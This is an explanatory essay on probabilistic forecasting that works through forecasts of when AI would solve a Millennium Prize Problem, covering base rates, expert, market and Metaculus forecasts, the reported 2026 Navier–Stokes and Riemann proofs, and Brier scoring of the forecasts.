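People interpret probability words very differently. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. In an online survey of about 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in 2018, readings of "a real possibility" covered roughly the same range.

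Words such as "likely" remain ambiguous even when they are officially defined. Directive 203, the US intelligence standard, defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines it as 66% or more. A 60% chance is therefore "likely" under the first definition but not the second. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that they typically took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as at least 90%, to mean much less. Putting the numerical range next to the words brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. A forecast should therefore always give a number, even if it also uses a word.

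A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Suppose people have solved 20 of 100 similar problems in one field and 1 of 5 in another. A simple base rate gives a forecast of 20% in both fields, but one more success would raise it to 21% in the first and 33% in the second. The second forecast therefore deserves much less confidence.

Under Directive 203, analysts should not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. "We are highly confident that this is unlikely" could mean that the chance is tiny or that good evidence supports a chance of 30%. It is clearer to give the probability first, then describe the evidence and how far one ordinary new result could move the forecast.

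### A model statement

The contest results in this example are real, but the forecasters and their probabilities are invented.

This forecast, made on 5 December 2026, gives a 20% probability that the bot team will beat the professional team by a statistically significant margin in a Metaculus contest that ends by 31 December 2027. The 95% interval for the bots' score must be entirely above zero in results that Metaculus publishes by 31 March 2028. The professionals scored higher in all six contests from July 2024 to summer 2026, but their lead fell from 20 points in April–June 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two leads were not significant, and the spring interval extended 3.6 points on each side of the score. The bots will probably keep improving, but the professionals can use better AI too. The bots would need a lead of about 4 points for a clear result, and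 could miss it through bad luck even if they were the better team. The 20% is the median of three forecasts (5%, 20% and 60%), and the mean is 28%. The forecaster at 60% expects the bots to improve fast enough to pull clearly ahead, while the forecaster at 5% thinks both teams are near the limit of what anyone can predict, which leaves little room for a 4-point lead. Confidence in the evidence is moderate because the contests compare both teams on the same questions, but only two have taken place since the bots nearly caught up. The next result could move the forecast to 11% or 43%. The forecast will be reviewed when Metaculus publishes its next results, or on 31 March 2027 if that comes first.

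## A full example: when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By September 2025, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003.

LEAP's panel was then forecasting when AI would help to solve another Millennium Prize Problem. An analyst who started the same forecast that month had a short record of past solutions, some impressive test results, and directly opposing views from two well-informed people.

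### What counts as solving one

LEAP asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who works on LEAP, explains the criteria in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Help from AI counts if five specialists would agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Mayland also takes "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute has recognised the solution.

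That second condition makes an early date almost impossible. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* (2022) require that an approved outlet publish the solution, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians worldwide generally accept it. The institute alone decides whether they have. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be in print by the end of 2025, and the wait can be longer than two years, as it was for the Poincaré conjecture, which took seven.

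Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" to solve a problem and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, but it doesn't require a decision from the institute. A proof that people and AI found together could therefore meet LEAP's criteria without meeting Metaculus's, and a proof by an AI working alone could meet Metaculus's criteria years before it met LEAP's.

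Neither wording asks simply whether AI can do the mathematics. A question closer to that would be:

> Will an AI system write a complete and correct solution to one of the six open problems by the end of 2027, by the end of 2030, or by the end of 2040? People may choose the problem and direct the work. Unreleased systems count, and there is no limit on cost. A proof-checking program or a panel of specialists named in advance must confirm the solution within a year of its announcement.

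### The evidence in September 2025

| Claim | Kind | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025 | Result | Students can solve such problems in hours with known methods |
| AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier | Result | The problems already have known answers |
| Google DeepMind was close to solving a prize problem (Demis Hassabis, January 2025) | Prediction | Outsiders had no proof to check |
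| AI was very far from contributing to any of the problems (Clay Institute president, June 2025) | Interpretation | It gave no date and no test |

Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and would do so within "a year or year and a half". The press later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

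Hassabis could see unpublished work that almost nobody else could. But he also had a company to promote, and a missed deadline would cause him only some embarrassment. His statement gets a C3 in the Admiralty system.

The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. This statement is also a C3. Bridson was well placed to judge the problems' difficulty and had no AI products to sell, though his institute's prize carries more prestige if AI can't solve them. He presumably could not see the laboratories' unreleased models or DeepMind's drafts.

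The two statements don't cancel out, even though their ratings are equal. Suppose the analyst had given DeepMind a 1% chance of solving Navier–Stokes by mid-2026, and thought Hassabis was five times as likely to speak this way if the project was on course as if it wasn't. His statement would raise the chance to about 5%. Bridson would probably have said the same thing either way, so his statement should hardly change the forecast for that project. His statement was better evidence about what published AI systems could do.

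### One solution in 25 years

One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. Mid-September 2025 was about 2.3 years before the end of 2027, 5.3 before the end of 2030 and 15.3 before the end of 2040. At that rate, the chance that anyone solves at least one problem is 1 − 0.96^2.3 = 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.

A single event gives very little evidence about the rate. A standard 95% interval runs from one solution in about 1,000 years to one every four and a half years, so the chance of a solution by 2030 could be between 0.5% and 69%.

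Mayland thinks even 4% a year is too high, because the problems are much older than the prize. They had been around for about 100 years on average, and one solution a century gives only about a 5% chance by 2030. But the institute chose only problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the years before then could not have included a success. The record since 2000 is therefore a fairer basis for the estimate, although it is short.

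The rate could be too high or too low for AI. People might solve some of the problems without AI, which lowers the chance that AI will solve one. But the rate reflects how often people have tried to solve these problems, and AI systems could try all six at once, which would raise the chance.

### What the forecasters thought

| Forecast | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
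|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, solution by anyone | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| LEAP experts, median | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

For 2027 and 2030, the median expert forecast almost exactly matched the base rate, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%, the top tenth were 95% or more, and the bottom tenth were 10% or less.

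The experts' written reasons show that part of this spread came from how they read the question. People with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speedup of human work as substantial assistance, while people with low forecasts applied the stricter standard. Many of the low forecasters had also noticed the two-year rule.

The rest was mostly disagreement about whether success on tests carries over to research. Forecasters with high estimates pointed to the Olympiad medals and the rise in FrontierMath scores. A mathematician with a low estimate replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Forecasters with low estimates often wrote that the problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs". One expert granted that AI could get new results from known techniques, but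 only results that the best mathematicians would find very easy.

The two sides also differed over how much AI would have to change. Most high forecasters expected ordinary improvements to language models to be enough, especially when combined with human collaborators and tools such as Lean, but many low forecasters thought solving a problem would take an entirely new kind of system. High forecasters often cited Hassabis, while low forecasters mostly ignored him or dismissed his claim as company promotion.

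Prediction markets were a little more optimistic. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. Manifold uses play money, and its prices can depend heavily on which users choose to trade. Another Manifold market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put 55% on the years 2025 to 2029. The two markets cover practically the same event, but only 46 people had traded on the second, compared with 173 on the first.

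Metaculus forecasts provide a rough check on the experts' 20%. In November 2025, forecasters there gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). On a related question, they gave a 25% chance that someone would solve the next problem by October 2028 and a 50% chance by September 2031, which implies about 44% by the end of 2030. Multiplying 44% by 38% gives about a 17% chance that AI will solve the next problem by then, close to the experts' estimate.

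AI researchers expected a much longer wait. According to Todd, AI Impacts' December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, and the median date was about 2054. At a 4% chance a year, the median date for a solution by anyone would be around 2042. The analyst could not have used the survey, because AI Impacts had not yet published it.

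### A forecast for the clean question

The answer is now known, so the forecast has to come from a simple rule applied to figures from 2025. The experts disagreed fundamentally about how mathematics works, and nobody could tell who was right, which favors using the mean rather than the median. Averaging the median and the two quartiles that LEAP reported gives an approximate mean: (10% + 20% + 50%) ÷ 3 = 27% by 2030, and (30% + 60% + 81%) ÷ 3 = 57% by 2040.

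LEAP gave no quartiles for 2027. If the yearly chance is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 27% by the end of 2030, the cumulative chance by the end of 2027 is 13%. This may be too high, because AI was improving and the yearly chance should therefore rise over time. It may also be too low, because some experts had lowered their forecasts to account for the two-year rule, which the clean question doesn't have. There is no good way to measure either effect, so the estimate stays at 13%. Raising it because of Hassabis's statement would count that statement twice, since the high forecasters had already used it.

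The forecast is therefore a 13% chance by the end of 2027, 27% by the end of 2030 and 57% by the end of 2040, with low confidence. A credible draft proof of any of the six problems would change it at once.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

The answer came a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI was training a new model, much more capable than any it had released, and decided to try it on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems.

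OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents that could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, and others the versions that ask for a counterexample. Separately, about 100 agents spent some 50 hours on an easier related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and found a flow that breaks down.

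Because of that success, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. It gave them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the proof into Lean code and check it.

The solution is a vortex that shrinks, stretches and accelerates until its speed becomes infinite, although the outside force on the fluid stays smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the solution relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a breakdown out of an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Their version needed a force too irregular for the prize problem, and the remaining step was to find a smooth one. Sébastien Bubeck of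 OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

### Riemann, November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

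Forecasters had not expected a second solution so soon. After Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters in LEAP's thirteenth wave gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the forecast was still in the 2040s in July and was 2035 just before the announcement.

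### Which wordings have come true

By 5 December 2026, the clean question had resolved yes. AI agents wrote the Navier–Stokes proof, people only directed them, and a program checked it the next day. The Riemann proof fits the question less well because Alpöge did more than direct the work. He writes that he had the starting idea of combining two methods and guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

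| Wording | Status on 5 December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes a complete solution and a program or panel confirms it | Met in September 2026 | Nothing |
| LEAP, as Mayland reads it | Open, and out of reach for 2027 | Recognition by the Clay Institute, and five specialists' view of AI's part |
| Metaculus, "operating independently" | Open | Publication in a journal, and a ruling on independence |
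| Clay Institute prize | Open until late 2028 at the earliest | Publication, two years' wait and general acceptance |

The Metaculus wording may never fit either proof. OpenAI chose the problem, reassigned the agents and carried ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. The source of some of the progress is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies using their work to find the proof, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes the company admitting that anonymised data from their use of its products may have helped improve its models.

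LEAP's specialists could also hesitate because they would have to agree that people probably could not have found the solution without AI. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves". Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. If it is correct, AI's contribution was original and important but perhaps not necessary.

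Experts can disagree about whether a problem has been solved even when it has an official statement. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem as written, but that many experts picture the problem without an outside force, and some might call the solution a loophole. That objection may not last, because Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the day of the Riemann proof. The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) lists among its sources a post by Tao from that day with "unforced Navier-Stokes singularity" in its title.

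The Clay Mathematics Institute is in no hurry. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, the institute accepts that the Riemann proof has passed formal verification but expects an "arduous" journey to human understanding. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. If many mathematicians agree with them, general acceptance could take years even though nobody doubts that the theorem is true.

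### Scoring the forecasts

These are Brier scores on the clean question, where lower is better and 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast from 2025 | By the end of 2027 | Score | By the end of 2030 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland | 2% | 0.96 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Todd | 7% | 0.86 | – | – |
| Base rate | 9% | 0.83 | 19% | 0.66 |
| LEAP experts, median | 10% | 0.81 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Worked forecast | 13% | 0.76 | 27% | 0.53 |
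| Manifold, 173 traders | – | – | 31% | 0.48 |
| Manifold, 46 traders | – | – | 55% | 0.20 |

Manifold's deadline was a year earlier, at the end of 2029. Only its thinly traded market did better than a 50% forecast would have. The worked forecast did slightly better than the experts' median, but one question can't show whether the averaging rule is any good, especially when the example was written after the event.

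The ranking for 2027 reverses if the Clay Institute has to recognise the solution. Its rules don't allow that before the autumn of 2028, so the outcome for 2027 will be no. Mayland's 2% then scores 0.0004, and the experts' 10% scores 0.01. Mayland was answering this version, and said finding the rule let him go almost to zero. The experts' median is harder to interpret, because 10% is far too high for anyone who applied the rule but may be an honest answer from someone who didn't.

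The strict version could still come true by 2030, but only if a journal publishes one of the proofs by the end of 2028 and the institute then acts almost as soon as its rules allow.

### What deserved more weight

Solving any one of the six problems would have been enough, so the easiest mattered most. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities argued about Millennium problems in general. Metaculus's forecasters considered them separately. In November 2025 they expected the next solution in 2031, but put the Yang–Mills problem at 2052, Riemann at 2059 and P versus NP at 2072. Public signs suggested that Navier–Stokes was closer than the rest. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved that the Euler equations break down under an irregular force. An analyst would have learned more by asking a specialist in each of the six fields how near a solution seemed than by looking at another benchmark.

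The sceptics were partly right about what AI could do. One of them had said it could extend known human techniques, and the Navier–Stokes proof did that. They were wrong to assume that no prize problem could be solved that way. The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for them. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge says the argument developed from an older one and includes steps from Claude that left him "in awe", but Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say how many new ideas it contains.

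Forecasters with low estimates should have given Hassabis more attention. He picked the right problem, and it was solved about two months after his 18 months ended. But a company other than DeepMind solved it, so he was also lucky. DeepMind did publish new solutions to fluid equations, which Live Science called impressive but still some distance from the prize problem. Bridson may have been right about the AI systems of June 2025, but his statement was a poor guide to those of September 2026.

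The biggest omission was the scale of effort. LEAP's summary of the panel's reasons doesn't mention how many attempts a company might pay for, and using the base rate meant assuming that attempts would continue at a human pace. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) in under a week. A rumour about a competitor prompted the attempt, so the exact month was partly due to chance. Even without it, a solution by the end of 2027 would have been likely once a model this strong existed.

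### Mistake or bad luck

If 20 independent events each have a 10% chance, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen, and people will write about that one. This example comes up often in discussions of AI forecasting because it was a surprise. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of June 2025 and resolved no, gets little attention. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* gave Riemann and Navier–Stokes 2% each, and they were right to give low probabilities. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* was also right when it appeared, three months before AI solved the problem.

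The superforecasters' 10% forecast for a second solution is easier to defend than it looks. At most 16 weeks of the year remained, so 10% implied a rate at least eight times the historical one. They also had good reason to be cautious, because OpenAI had just tried its best system on all the open prize problems and solved one. But OpenAI released 706 significant results in October, and a forecaster who saw those should have given a higher probability.

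Claude's own forecast is harder to excuse. Asked whether the Riemann hypothesis would be solved within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The historical rate of 4% a year, shared among the remaining problems, gives each a little under 0.1% over 40 days. So Claude's answer was roughly what the record before 2026 would suggest, with no adjustment for the solution of Navier–Stokes. Mowshowitz adds that the question was itself evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist.

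A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to a first solution by the end of 2027, and later 10% to a second by the end of 2026, gave the pair a 1% chance. The second forecast came after the first result, so multiplying the two does not count the same surprise twice. Someone who said 30% both times gave the pair 9%, which makes the outcome nine times as likely under their forecasts. This evidence is real but not overwhelming, and it becomes much stronger alongside the earlier forecasts for the MATH benchmark, the Olympiad and FrontierMath, which were also too low. Together, these results suggest that forecasters misjudged mathematics rather than had bad luck. Todd, who calls his own 7% forecast "woefully off", agrees.

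After the Riemann proof, some traders may have overcorrected. On one real-money market, the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the jump was an overreaction. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. To justify that, the Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be settled before 2028 as if it won't.
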